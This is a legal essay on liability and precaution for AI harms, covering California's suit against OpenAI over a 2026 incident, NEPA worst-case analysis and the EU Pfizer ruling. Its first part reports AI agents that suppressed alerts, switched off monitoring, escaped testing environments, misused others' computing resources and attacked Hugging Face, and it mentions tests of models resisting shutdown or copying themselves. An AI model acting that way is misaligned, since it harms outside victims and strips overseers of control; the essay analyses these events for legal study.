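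The usual remedy for a public nuisance is abatement, an order to remove the dangerous condition or pay for its removal. LexPlug's *County of Santa Clara v. Atlantic Richfield Co*, a summary of an earlier ruling in the paint litigation, explains that a court can grant this before anyone is physically injured. Unlike an award of damages, abatement requires only a danger and no measurable loss, so a court can order lead paint removed before any particular child is poisoned. Abatement therefore avoids the rule in the first *Wagon Mound* case that a defendant owes nothing until the damage has happened.

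Foreseeability still matters, mostly as a question of what the defendant knew. The paint companies were liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. Proof that they should have known would not have been enough, so in this respect the test is harder to meet than the one for negligence. But the defendant only has to know of the hazard, not who will be hurt or how. This probably explains why Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI may answer that the claim is really about carelessness. In private disputes, California's appeal courts have held that a nuisance claim based on a lack of care must have the same outcome as the equivalent negligence claim. A judge who applied that reasoning here would bring back the usual questions about duty and foreseeability.

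Bonta must also show that the danger continues. California judges grant injunctions on evidence of a realistic prospect of future harm, and fear of what might happen is not enough. Part of Bonta's evidence is OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

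### Unfair competition

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure testing but did not provide them. If that is right, the promises were misleading whether or not anyone could have foreseen the attack, so this claim is easier to prove. The claim also makes OpenAI's published safety policies a legal risk for the company. Headwaters Wire reports the allegation that OpenAI never implemented the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A developer could reduce this kind of liability by promising less, although California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

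The state is asking for penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what the judge counts. If each of 80 losses of control in testing is a violation, the penalty is small:

80 × 2 × 2,500 = 400,000 dollars.

If each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the state attributes to the attacking agents is a violation, the total rises to $88 million. Neither sum reflects how much worse the attack could have been. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up the profits from the practices he objects to, which could cost the company far more.

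A state can sue for negligence. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general pleaded negligence and strict liability alongside public nuisance. Bonta has less to gain from a claim that requires proof of an injury, because California, unlike Florida, is not seeking damages.

### How earlier incidents make later ones foreseeable

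The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the harm was foreseeable, starting with OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and attack them without human help, and that they might deceive people or cause damage to complete a task. It also alleges that the company deliberately omitted from its experimental models safeguards that it builds into public ones, and tested the experimental models in an environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, according to the complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources.

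The last allegation is by far the most important. A general warning about AI and cyberattacks could refer to criminals who use AI, but agents that escaped in June had already done half of what they did in July. OpenAI gave this some support by setting 26 June as the start of the period for METR's team to investigate, so that it would include activity leading up to the attack. The state still has to prove what the company's staff saw. "Ignored" and "missed" also have different legal consequences, because ignoring a sign means knowing about it, while missing one is at most careless.

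Bonta's best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents before July can help to show that the company should have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face, and only those its staff knew about can show that it did foresee it. Incidents that happened or came to light afterwards are evidence about future attacks. They include break-ins at foreign government databases holding health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI. These later incidents may matter more than the earlier ones to a judge deciding whether to order abatement.

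California's courts have already considered whether a claimant must point to past incidents to show that a harm was foreseeable. In *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital* (1985), a doctor had been shot in a hospital car park. The state's Supreme Court refused to require proof of an earlier similar crime, because under such a rule the first victim would always lose. Eight years later, in *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center*, it partly retreated. A woman raped by an intruder at work argued that the shopping centre should have hired security guards. The court held that because guards are expensive, requiring them takes a high degree of foreseeability, which a claimant can rarely establish without earlier similar incidents. Purse snatchings at the centre were too different to count. The court added that less foreseeability may be enough to require simple precautions.

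Those decisions concern landowners and criminals, but their reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A developer should perhaps have monitored its agents even before the first escape, because monitoring is a small burden compared with the harm from a break-in at another company. A claimant who thinks the developer should have stopped training will need a record of incidents. Such a record has existed since July 2026, and other developers can hardly claim to be unaware of it. One developer's accident can put the rest on notice, just as the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer could learn of the danger from fires on other ships.

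### Known unpredictability

Bonta's lawyers also write that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". This seems to conflict with "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI could argue that nobody can foresee what an unpredictable system will do.

The rule that a defendant need only foresee the general kind of harm answers most of this objection. The owner of a dog that has bitten several people cannot predict whom it will bite next, but can predict that it will bite someone, and its erratic temper is a reason to keep it on a lead. Similarly, probably nobody at OpenAI predicted that hundreds of isolated agents would organise themselves and attack a company to learn about a scoring program. Even one of METR's investigators titled an essay about it in Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But OpenAI had told its agents to practise breaking into software, and they broke into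 software they were not supposed to touch. That description is less detailed but still specific enough for a developer to know what to guard against.

Unpredictability alone should not make a harm foreseeable, though. If it did, every harm would be foreseeable to a developer whose system might do anything, and the foreseeability test would exclude nothing. This attack was foreseeable if the state can prove that OpenAI knew its agents could hack and had evidence that they were already getting out. A claimant who says another harm was foreseeable should have to produce comparable evidence about that harm. For a permanent loss of control, the evidence might come from tests in which models resist being shut down or copy themselves to other computers.

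### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

This reply helps the state on foreseeability. If every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI knew about it too, and the case about tugs without radios shows that a whole industry can be careless. The reply is more useful to OpenAI when the judge considers what to order. In September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers did not expect better security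 controls alone to prevent similar incidents. If the researchers are right, removing the danger might require restricting model development itself, which would cost OpenAI a great deal while its competitors could carry on.

According to the complaint, OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models on 25 September but resumed on 1 October. That six-day pause provides little evidence of how burdensome a long one would be. The judge could begin with less burdensome measures, such as requiring OpenAI to monitor its tests closely enough to notice a two-day attack before the victim does.

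### The catastrophe outside the case

In a newsletter on 22 November, after filing the lawsuit, Bonta wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). A public-interest law nonprofit had filed another lawsuit about the attack in September, also alleging that the company knew its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

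Neither lawsuit requires a judge to decide whether AI could permanently escape human control. Bonta's lawyers dismiss "science fiction fantasies" about rogue systems and blame the attack on a company that put growth ahead of safety. Later they quote current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state could win on every claim without proving those employees right, so a victory would settle little about the larger danger. The strategy is still sensible, because a judge will find careless testing easier to understand than human extinction.

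Four nonprofits have tried the more ambitious approach. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed four days before Bonta's, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The nonprofits treat the year's incidents as early signs of catastrophe and quote the industry's own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and researchers at Google DeepMind wrote of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". A company can't easily call a danger far-fetched after its chief executive has said this. But a quotation doesn't show that the estimate is sound, or which precaution would help. Private plaintiffs under this law must also have lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general.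 California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight the practice it is challenging, so the nonprofits may be able to meet it. They would still have to prove a realistic prospect of catastrophe.

For contained incidents, Bonta's case could establish that a company endangers the public by testing agents without adequate supervision, and that it should expect that agents trained to hack will attack outsiders. The ruling would bind other judges only if an appeal court agreed, which can take many years. Santa Clara County began the lead paint litigation in 2000, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2017, and the companies settled two years later. If OpenAI settles early, it may accept useful restrictions, but the case would set no precedent.

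A later claimant could use such a precedent to argue that permanent loss of control is the same kind of harm on a larger scale, as a severe burn is the same kind of injury as a slight one. A judge might equally decide that a break-in at a website and the end of human control are too different to compare, like the theft of a purse and a rape. More incidents of increasing severity would strengthen the claimant's argument, though the METR investigator who was surprised by the attack called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

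## The American rule on worst-case analysis, 1978 to 2026

Negligence and nuisance claims usually follow an accident, but the National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires American federal agencies to study the harm a project might do before they approve it. Regulations issued in 1978 required an agency that lacked important information to describe the worst that could happen. In 1986 the government replaced that requirement with one based on scientific evidence, and in 2025 it removed the replacement.

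### Environmental impact statements

An agency must write an environmental impact statement before it takes any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement describes the expected effects, the unavoidable harm and the alternatives. The agency publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to them in the final version. If officials are unsure whether the effects would be significant, they can begin with a shorter environmental assessment and stop there if they conclude that the effects would be minor.

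Officials may still approve a harmful project. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State, the Supreme Court wrote that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the entire local mule deer herd would be lost, provided it had studied the loss first.

The Act originally contained nothing about uncertainty, so judges had to decide how much guessing an agency must do. According to *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA* (Aagaard, 2012), judges in the 1970s adopted a "rule of reason" that let agencies ignore remote and speculative possibilities. In a 1975 case about two nuclear reactors, a court accepted that a meltdown was so improbable that the Atomic Energy Commission did not have to examine its consequences fully.

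### The 1978 text and a tanker in Galveston Bay

In 1977 President Carter ordered the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act, to write regulations that would bind every agency. One of them, 40 CFR 1502.22, required an agency to disclose when information was missing. If the information was essential to choosing among the alternatives and the cost of obtaining it was not exorbitant, the agency had to obtain it. If the cost was exorbitant, or if the information was important but nobody knew how to obtain it, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. An agency that decided to go ahead had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the worst case was.

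The leading decision on this text is the Fifth Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983). The circuits are regional federal appeals courts, and their rulings do not bind one another. A city port utility and a private company wanted to build an oil terminal in Galveston Bay, Texas, for supertankers of up to 320,000 tons. Tankers already using the bay averaged 50,000 tons. About 98 percent of the state's commercial fishing industry depended on fish that spend part of their lives in the bay. The builders needed permits from the Army Corps of Engineers, so the Corps had to write an impact statement. It modeled an average spill over 24 hours and concluded that any spill would have only a minor impact on the bay as a whole.

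The Sierra Club wanted to know what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in Galveston Bay. Nobody could model such a spill beyond the first day, and the trial judge dismissed the analysis as guesswork. The Fifth Circuit disagreed. It held that an agency had to analyze a disaster even if it was remote, and should consider how remote it was afterwards, when deciding whether to issue the permits. The court accepted that a worst-case analysis would be less rigorous than the rest of the environmental impact statement, because its purpose was to go beyond what scientists could measure. The analysis still needed some factual basis, which in this case could come from the bay's known tides and currents.

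Under this ruling, a disaster's probability no longer counted in the threshold test, only in the weighing. The judges still excluded imagined disasters with no firm basis in evidence, which they called "phantasmagoria".

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, went further in two cases about spraying herbicides on forests in Oregon. In *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), it suggested that even a 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe would require analysis. The 50-million-dollar precaution in the earlier example is well worth buying at that probability, so the court's position was not extreme.

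### Why the Council changed the rule

The Council objected more to the lack of evidence in the herbicide case than to the low probability. It complained in a notice in the Federal Register (1985), the government's official journal, that the court had ordered an agency to assume that herbicides cause cancer, although the agency maintained that no credible data showed this at any dose. The Council also argued that the search for a worst case has no natural end, because anyone can make a scenario worse by adding another variable. It quoted Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, as saying that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

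The Council first tried to solve this in August 1983 with draft guidance that would have let agencies ignore harms with an extremely low probability. In *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (1983), Nicholas Yost, who had led the drafting of the 1978 regulations, replied that the guidance would defeat the regulations' purpose. The worst-case requirement was meant for agencies that did not know what the effects of a project would be. Such an agency often can't tell whether a harm is probable enough to pass a threshold, because it lacks the information needed to estimate the probability. The Council withdrew the guidance in 1984.

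The final text, which the Council published in the Federal Register (1986), has no numerical cutoff:

| | 1978 text | 1986 text |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Significant adverse effects | Reasonably foreseeable significant adverse effects |
| Information is missing | Disclose the gap | Disclose the gap |
| It is essential and the cost is not exorbitant | Obtain it | Obtain it |
| It costs too much, or nobody knows how to get it | Weigh the project against the possible harm, and include a worst-case analysis if going ahead | Explain why the gap matters, summarize the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods |
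| Probability of the harm | Required | Optional |
| Unlikely catastrophes | Covered even if remote | Covered if the analysis has credible scientific support, is not "pure conjecture" and is within the rule of reason |

The Council kept the weighing of risks and benefits but moved it to the end of the process, when officials have the finished statement.

Even its drafters were unclear about whether the new text contained a threshold test. In 1985 the Council called scientific credibility the "threshold" for the new duties. In 1986 it agreed with a commenter that credibility was only a standard for the evidence, and that missing information triggered the duties. In practice the evidence requirement still worked as a threshold, because the text covered only reasonably foreseeable harms, and an unlikely catastrophe counted as one only if the analysis of it had credible support.

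Weiss (1988), in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, defended the change as a "qualitative probability threshold". But credible evidence of a danger need not show that it is probable. Aagaard points out that scientists can reliably predict some risk of a catastrophic earthquake in Pennsylvania, though the risk is negligible. The 1986 text also covered disasters that scientists may be able to explain convincingly without being able to estimate their probability. It required agencies to report "responsible opposing views", so a scientific minority could get a danger considered if its methods were sound.

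The two texts would therefore often have led to the same result. The Council considered its new rule consistent with the Galveston decision, because there was enough information about the bay to analyze a huge spill. The texts differed over harms for which nobody had credible evidence. European judges similarly exclude conjecture when they review precautionary bans.

### The Supreme Court and the calls to bring the rule back

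The Ninth Circuit continued to demand worst-case analyses after 1986. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) describes two such rulings that the Supreme Court had agreed to review. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the 1978 regulation had merely written down what courts already required, so the Council could not abolish the duty by changing the regulation.

The Supreme Court reversed one of the two rulings, in the ski resort case, on 1 May 1989. The justices found that earlier courts had required agencies to describe harms despite uncertainty, but had never required a worst-case analysis. They also found that the Act did not require one and that the Council had good reasons for the change. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* notes that five weeks before the ruling, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than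 ten million gallons of oil, overwhelming efforts to contain it.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, several American law professors called for the 1978 rule to return. Aagaard opposed this. Agencies tend to play down unlikely risks and their opponents tend to concentrate on them, so he expected the two sides to argue about which scenario was the worst rather than plan for a range of outcomes. He also noted that another law had already required BP, the company drilling the well, to plan for a worst-case spill, and that BP had done it badly.

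BP's plan is good evidence that a legal requirement does not by itself produce careful analysis. It is weaker evidence against the 1978 rule, because outsiders could enforce that rule in court. In Galveston, the Sierra Club sued before construction started and won an order requiring a proper analysis.

### Risks that nobody can quantify

Nuclear regulators argued instead that they could leave out a danger because nobody could quantify it. A citizens' group wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider both severe accidents and sabotage at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, 25 miles from Philadelphia (Third Circuit 1989). According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the judges refused to treat severe accidents as remote and speculative, and held that the Commission should have considered design changes that would make such accidents less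 harmful. But they allowed it to leave out sabotage. One judge dissented on that point, finding no law that let the Commission ignore a risk because it was unquantifiable.

The Ninth Circuit adopted the dissenter's view in 2006, in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had approved a storage site for spent nuclear fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California without considering the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. It argued that an attack was too remote to consider and that its probability could not be determined. The judges found the first argument hard to believe because the Commission had begun a "top to bottom" review of security against the same threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

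The judges answered that, even without knowing how likely an attack is, analysts can study how attackers might strike, where a site is vulnerable and how much radiation might escape. The Commission already did this, having required nuclear plants since 1977 to prepare for a hypothetical attack by attackers whose number, weapons and tactics it specified.

The Commission also objected that it no longer had to do worst-case analyses. The judges agreed that it didn't, but the local group had asked for something different, the range of likely effects if an attack happened. The Commission also could not use secrecy as a reason to refuse, because it could keep its findings confidential and still accept information from the public.

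The group gained little in the end. The Commission wrote a supplement concluding that an attack would have no significant environmental impact, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the supplement in 2011.

The Third Circuit reached the opposite result in 2009, when New Jersey asked the Commission to consider an attack by aircraft on the Oyster Creek plant before renewing its license. The court, as quoted by Aagaard, found no "reasonably close causal relationship" between renewing a license and a terrorist attack. It added that the Commission had already considered sabotage in a general study of license renewals. The Ninth Circuit thought this causal test belonged to a different kind of case. The Supreme Court had used it in 1983, when people living near the Three Mile Island plant feared psychological harm from the reopening of a reactor. The justices had expressly set aside the effects of an actual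 accident.

Aagaard suggests that the judges in California may simply have been more worried about terrorism than those in the Third Circuit. If so, whether a risk counts as "remote and speculative" depends on the judges as well as the evidence.

The California decision is the best answer to an official who says that a danger without a probability cannot be analyzed. It works less well for a permanent loss of control over AI. Analysts know what a breached fuel cask would release, but to analyze a loss of control they would first need detailed scenarios of the kind that Carpenter and colleagues propose.

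### *Seven County* and the end of the Council's regulations

On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had rejected the board's impact statement, mainly because the board had not fully examined the additional drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, and the majority held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even if it can foresee them, and that judges must defer substantially to agencies on how far an analysis should go.

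The case concerned the probable effects of other projects, not unlikely catastrophes, so it did not overrule the Ninth Circuit's decision on terrorism. But it made a similar decision harder to reach. An agency that calls a danger too speculative can now expect more deference from judges, and one that attributes the harm to an intervening cause can cite reasoning close to the Third Circuit's.

By then the Council had removed its regulations. President Trump revoked Carter's 1977 order on 20 January 2025. The Council issued an interim rule that February and made it final on 8 January 2026. In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), it explained that without Carter's order it had no authority to bind other agencies. It had received about 108,000 comments, roughly 90,000 of them form letters, and did not change the rule in response. The removed regulations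 included the sentence on low-probability catastrophes, which had survived later revisions largely intact.

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" remains in force because Congress added it to the Act itself in 2023, though without defining it. An agency must write a full impact statement if an action has a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the environment. If the action has no such effect, or if the significance of the effect is unknown, the shorter assessment is enough. An agency that does not know how serious a harm would be must therefore still look into it, though less thoroughly.

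Agencies now write their own procedures. Several have kept a definition from the Council's 2020 regulations, under which an effect is reasonably foreseeable if it is likely enough that a person of ordinary prudence would take it into account. This is close to the negligence standard and, as in the second *Wagon Mound* case, it need not exclude unlikely disasters, since a prudent person insures a house that will probably never burn down. But an agency can also use the word "likely" to exclude them. Under the 1986 text, it could not dismiss a well-supported risk of catastrophe merely because the probability was low.

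### What the Act would reach in AI development

A company that trains an AI model in its own data center does not need federal approval, so the Act does not apply to the training. The Act covers private projects only when they depend on a federal decision, as the Galveston terminal did. The builders of a data center might need such a decision, for example a permit to fill a wetland or a lease on federal land.

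Officials would then study the building's effects on water, land and air. If opponents asked them to consider what the models trained there might do, the officials could answer that *Seven County* lets them treat training as a separate activity. They could also cite a 1988 case about radio towers that the Air Force wanted to build for use during a nuclear war. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the towers' connection to a nuclear war was too weak to require an analysis of the war. Opponents of a particle collider who sued under the same Act faced a similar problem, because the machine was in Europe and only partly American.

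The Act is more likely to apply when an agency uses AI itself. If the agency that runs a dam wanted an AI agent to control the floodgates, it could hardly deny that a malfunction might flood the valley below. A flood is a change in the physical environment, and engineers know how to estimate the damage. The agency could much more easily dismiss a permanent loss of control over the AI as speculative, especially now that no regulation requires it to summarize the evidence.

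Some states have their own versions of the Act, and California's covers private projects that need state or local approval. A county there would have to review a proposed data center unless an exemption applied, but county planners have little expertise in how AI systems behave.

If Congress ever required a federal license to train the most powerful models, the licensing agency would probably have to comply with the Act unless Congress exempted it. Opponents of a license could then use the Diablo Canyon argument, because officials who test models for signs that they might escape human control would struggle to explain why that possibility was too remote for an environmental review. The agency could still grant the license after describing the danger in full.

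## Pfizer v Council and the European precautionary principle

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, American officials must describe a danger but may still approve the project. The precautionary principle, by contrast, lets a public authority restrict a product before anyone has proved that it does harm. In Pfizer v Council, a dispute over an antibiotic in animal feed, a European court had to decide in 2002 how much evidence such a restriction requires.

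### Rio and the Commission's guidelines

The best-known version of the principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. It does not specify how much evidence of a threat is required, and it allows governments to delay a measure because it would cost too much.

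The European treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with the environment and do not define it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set out how it would apply the principle in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), partly to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. Officials may invoke the principle once someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientists have evaluated it as fully as they can but still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. The evaluation does not have to be quantitative. The Commission cited a trade dispute over growth hormones, in which the World Trade Organization's appeal body refused to require a quantitative risk assessment or a minimum degree of risk.

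Officials may still decide not to act. If they do act, the measure should be proportionate, treat similar products alike and be consistent with earlier measures. They should compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, revise the measure as the science develops, and be able to make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. The Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

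According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers usually bear the burden of proving that a product is dangerous. The exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before sale. For other products, officials may require the producer to prove safety in a particular case, but not as a general rule.

### Virginiamycin

Farmers had given virginiamycin to animals for over thirty years. Small doses in the feed made pigs, poultry and calves grow faster and reach slaughter weight on less food. Doctors did not use it, but they used other drugs from the same family, the streptogramins. One of these, Synercid, was a possible last resort for hospital patients whose infections no longer responded to the antibiotic vancomycin.

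The fear was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and therefore to other streptogramins. People might then swallow those bacteria in undercooked meat. The bacteria could settle in the gut and cause an infection, or pass their resistance genes to other bacteria that cause disease. Nobody had shown that this had happened with streptogramins.

Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998. Its own veterinary laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat to public health, because Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins. The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion. In July the committee replied that Denmark had produced no new evidence that resistance was transferring to humans, and that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk in Denmark. It shared the general concern, but wanted data on how much resistance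 came from livestock before anyone made a full risk assessment. It was confident that no danger would arise while scientists gathered the data.

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers adopt laws, banned virginiamycin anyway in December 1998, along with three other antibiotics. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban. The court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh public health (*Press Release No 48/99*, 1999). On 11 September 2002, the court upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002).

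### Between proof and conjecture

Pfizer's lawyers told the judges that withdrawing the product would have been justified after the first infection, the first proof that resistant bacteria had colonised a person, or the first proof of a transfer to a human. The judges answered that precaution is meant to prevent those events, and that an authority that had to wait for them could never use the principle in time. An authority can therefore act without conclusive evidence that a risk is real or of how serious the harm would be.

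The judges also ruled that a measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" (quoted in Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). They reasoned that nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed poses no risk at all, now or in the future, so if conjecture were enough, officials could ban any additive.

The judges separated a hazard, which is anything that could do harm, from a risk, which involves some probability that it will. Pfizer admitted that virginiamycin was a hazard, and the Council admitted that a hazard alone would not have justified the ban, since every modern drug is one. But the judges did not ask for an estimate of the probability. They let the political institutions decide what level of risk was unacceptable and consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm would be. Reversibility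 mattered because experts had testified that antibiotic resistance is practically irreversible.

The American rule of 1986 also excluded "pure conjecture", but it determined which dangers an agency had to study. The European limit determines when an authority may ban something, so it is surprising that the judges required so little evidence.

### The evidence that was enough

The Council relied on several findings:

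- Danish researchers had found resistant bacteria of the species *Enterococcus faecium* in 22 percent of pork products and 54 percent of poultry products from shops.
- A Dutch farmer and one of his turkeys carried resistant bacteria with the same genetic fingerprint.
- In a laboratory dish, a resistance gene had moved from one strain of the bacteria to a nearly identical one.
- The same gene had moved between such strains in the guts of live rats.

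Pfizer's experts found weaknesses in all of them. The bacteria in the meat might have come from somewhere else. The farmer could have infected the turkey, or both could have picked up the bacteria from a third source. The rat experiment used nearly identical strains, which exchange genes much more easily than different ones do, and the rats did not have normal gut bacteria. In thirty years of use, nobody had reported a patient with a streptogramin-resistant infection that came from an animal.

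The judges accepted that the studies were imperfect, but experts on both sides had told them that better evidence was almost impossible to get. *Enterococcus faecium* is everywhere, so nobody can trace a particular bacterium to its source, and the Council's expert said that nobody can observe two bacteria exchanging genes outside a laboratory. Pfizer also conceded that each step in the chain was possible, and disputed only whether and how often the steps occurred.

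Evidence about another drug helped to fill the gap. Researchers had found bacteria resistant to vancomycin in healthy people living where farmers used a related antibiotic as a growth promoter. When volunteers swallowed such bacteria from food animals, the bacteria multiplied in their guts for a while. In the companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the court went further and upheld the ban on a second antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although the scientific committee had given no opinion on it before the ban. According to the court's press release in Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the institutions could rely on what scientists knew about similar antibiotics.

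The Council could also reject the committee's conclusion. The judges wrote that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority", because experts do not answer to voters. An institution that rejects expert advice must give reasons whose scientific level is at least equal to that of the advice. The Council did so largely by drawing on the committee's own analysis and on reports from other experts. A World Health Organization meeting in 1997 had called further resistance of this kind undesirable, and thirteen experts on the Dutch Health Council had recommended phasing out antibiotic growth promoters.

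Segnana thinks the court was right to leave the decision to politicians, since scientists have no special authority to decide which risks a society should accept. I agree, but the limit on conjecture is weaker than it sounds, because the judges looked only for manifest errors and declined to choose between the two groups of experts. A public authority is therefore likely to win if it has a few imperfect studies and the support of some respectable scientists.

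### What later cases added

The court cited a case that fell below the limit. Norway had refused to allow cornflakes with added vitamins and iron, mainly because Norwegians did not need the extra nutrients. The EFTA Court, which hears disputes involving Norway, ruled against Norway in 2001 because a lack of need is not evidence of danger.

*Pfizer* permits authorities to act but does not oblige them to. In *Blaise* (2019), campaigners tried to use the precautionary principle to impose such an obligation. They had damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller in south-western France, and at their criminal trial they argued that the EU's pesticide law was too lax to be valid. *Fact or Fiction* analyses the ruling of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The judges held that the principle binds lawmakers when they design an approval system, which must give officials enough information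 to assess the risks. They found that the pesticide law met this requirement. The manufacturer may supply the safety studies, but officials must also consider other reliable research and must not automatically give the manufacturer's studies more weight.

Opponents of a product have a better chance in court when the law already requires proof of safety. In 2007 Sweden persuaded the Court of First Instance to annul the EU's approval of another weedkiller, paraquat, because solid evidence reasonably raised doubts about its safety. In 2018 the same court, by then called the General Court, upheld restrictions on three insecticides that endanger bees but struck down most of the restrictions on a fourth, fipronil, because the Commission had not compared the consequences of restricting it with those of doing nothing. An authority can therefore lose even when it has enough evidence of a risk.

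### Precautions that are dangerous too

The ban on virginiamycin illustrates Sunstein's objection that strict precaution forbids every option. Two industry federations argued that without the additive more animals would fall ill, so farmers would use more antibiotics as medicine or buy unauthorised products, which might increase resistance. A rule against anything that might endanger health would therefore forbid both the additive and the ban. The court avoided this problem by letting the Council compare the two dangers, and it rejected the federations' argument.

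The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a more general solution in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). Any version of the principle has to specify how much evidence of a threat is needed and how bad the harm must be. Steel adds that the version used to justify a precaution must not also prohibit it. If a few imperfect studies were enough to justify banning the additive, a few equally good studies of sick animals would be enough to rule out the ban. A supporter of the ban therefore has to find a standard of evidence that the danger from the additive meets and the danger from the ban does not.

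In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein still defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes. Under this principle, when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability, regulators may take special measures against it, but they must consider what those measures cost and whether the measures create other catastrophic risks.

### When the worst-case rule works

Gardiner's version of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, has similar restrictions. Suppose a company can train a powerful AI model with or without isolating it from the internet, or abandon it. Suppose also that isolation works and costs 50 million dollars. Abandoning the model gives up benefits worth a trillion dollars. A model that escapes control causes a loss of 10 trillion dollars, and so does a pandemic that only this model could have stopped. The table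 shows the loss in each case.

| Option | Nothing goes wrong | The model tries to escape | The pandemic comes | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train without isolation | 0 | $10 trillion | 0 | $10 trillion |
| Train with isolation | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Abandon the model | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $11 trillion | $11 trillion |

The rule clearly favours isolation, and applying it does not require knowing the probability of either disaster. Gardiner's other conditions also hold, as they did for the earlier $50 million precaution.

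If isolation does not work, which is plausible after the escapes of 2026, the only remaining options are to train the model or abandon it, and both can end in catastrophe. The rule favours training, because its worst outcome would cost 10 trillion, compared with 11 trillion for abandoning the model. But if the pandemic would cost 8 trillion instead of 10, the worst outcome of abandoning the model falls to 9 trillion and the rule favours that option. The choice therefore depends on a guess about the cost of a hypothetical pandemic, and the rule ignores how likely either disaster is.

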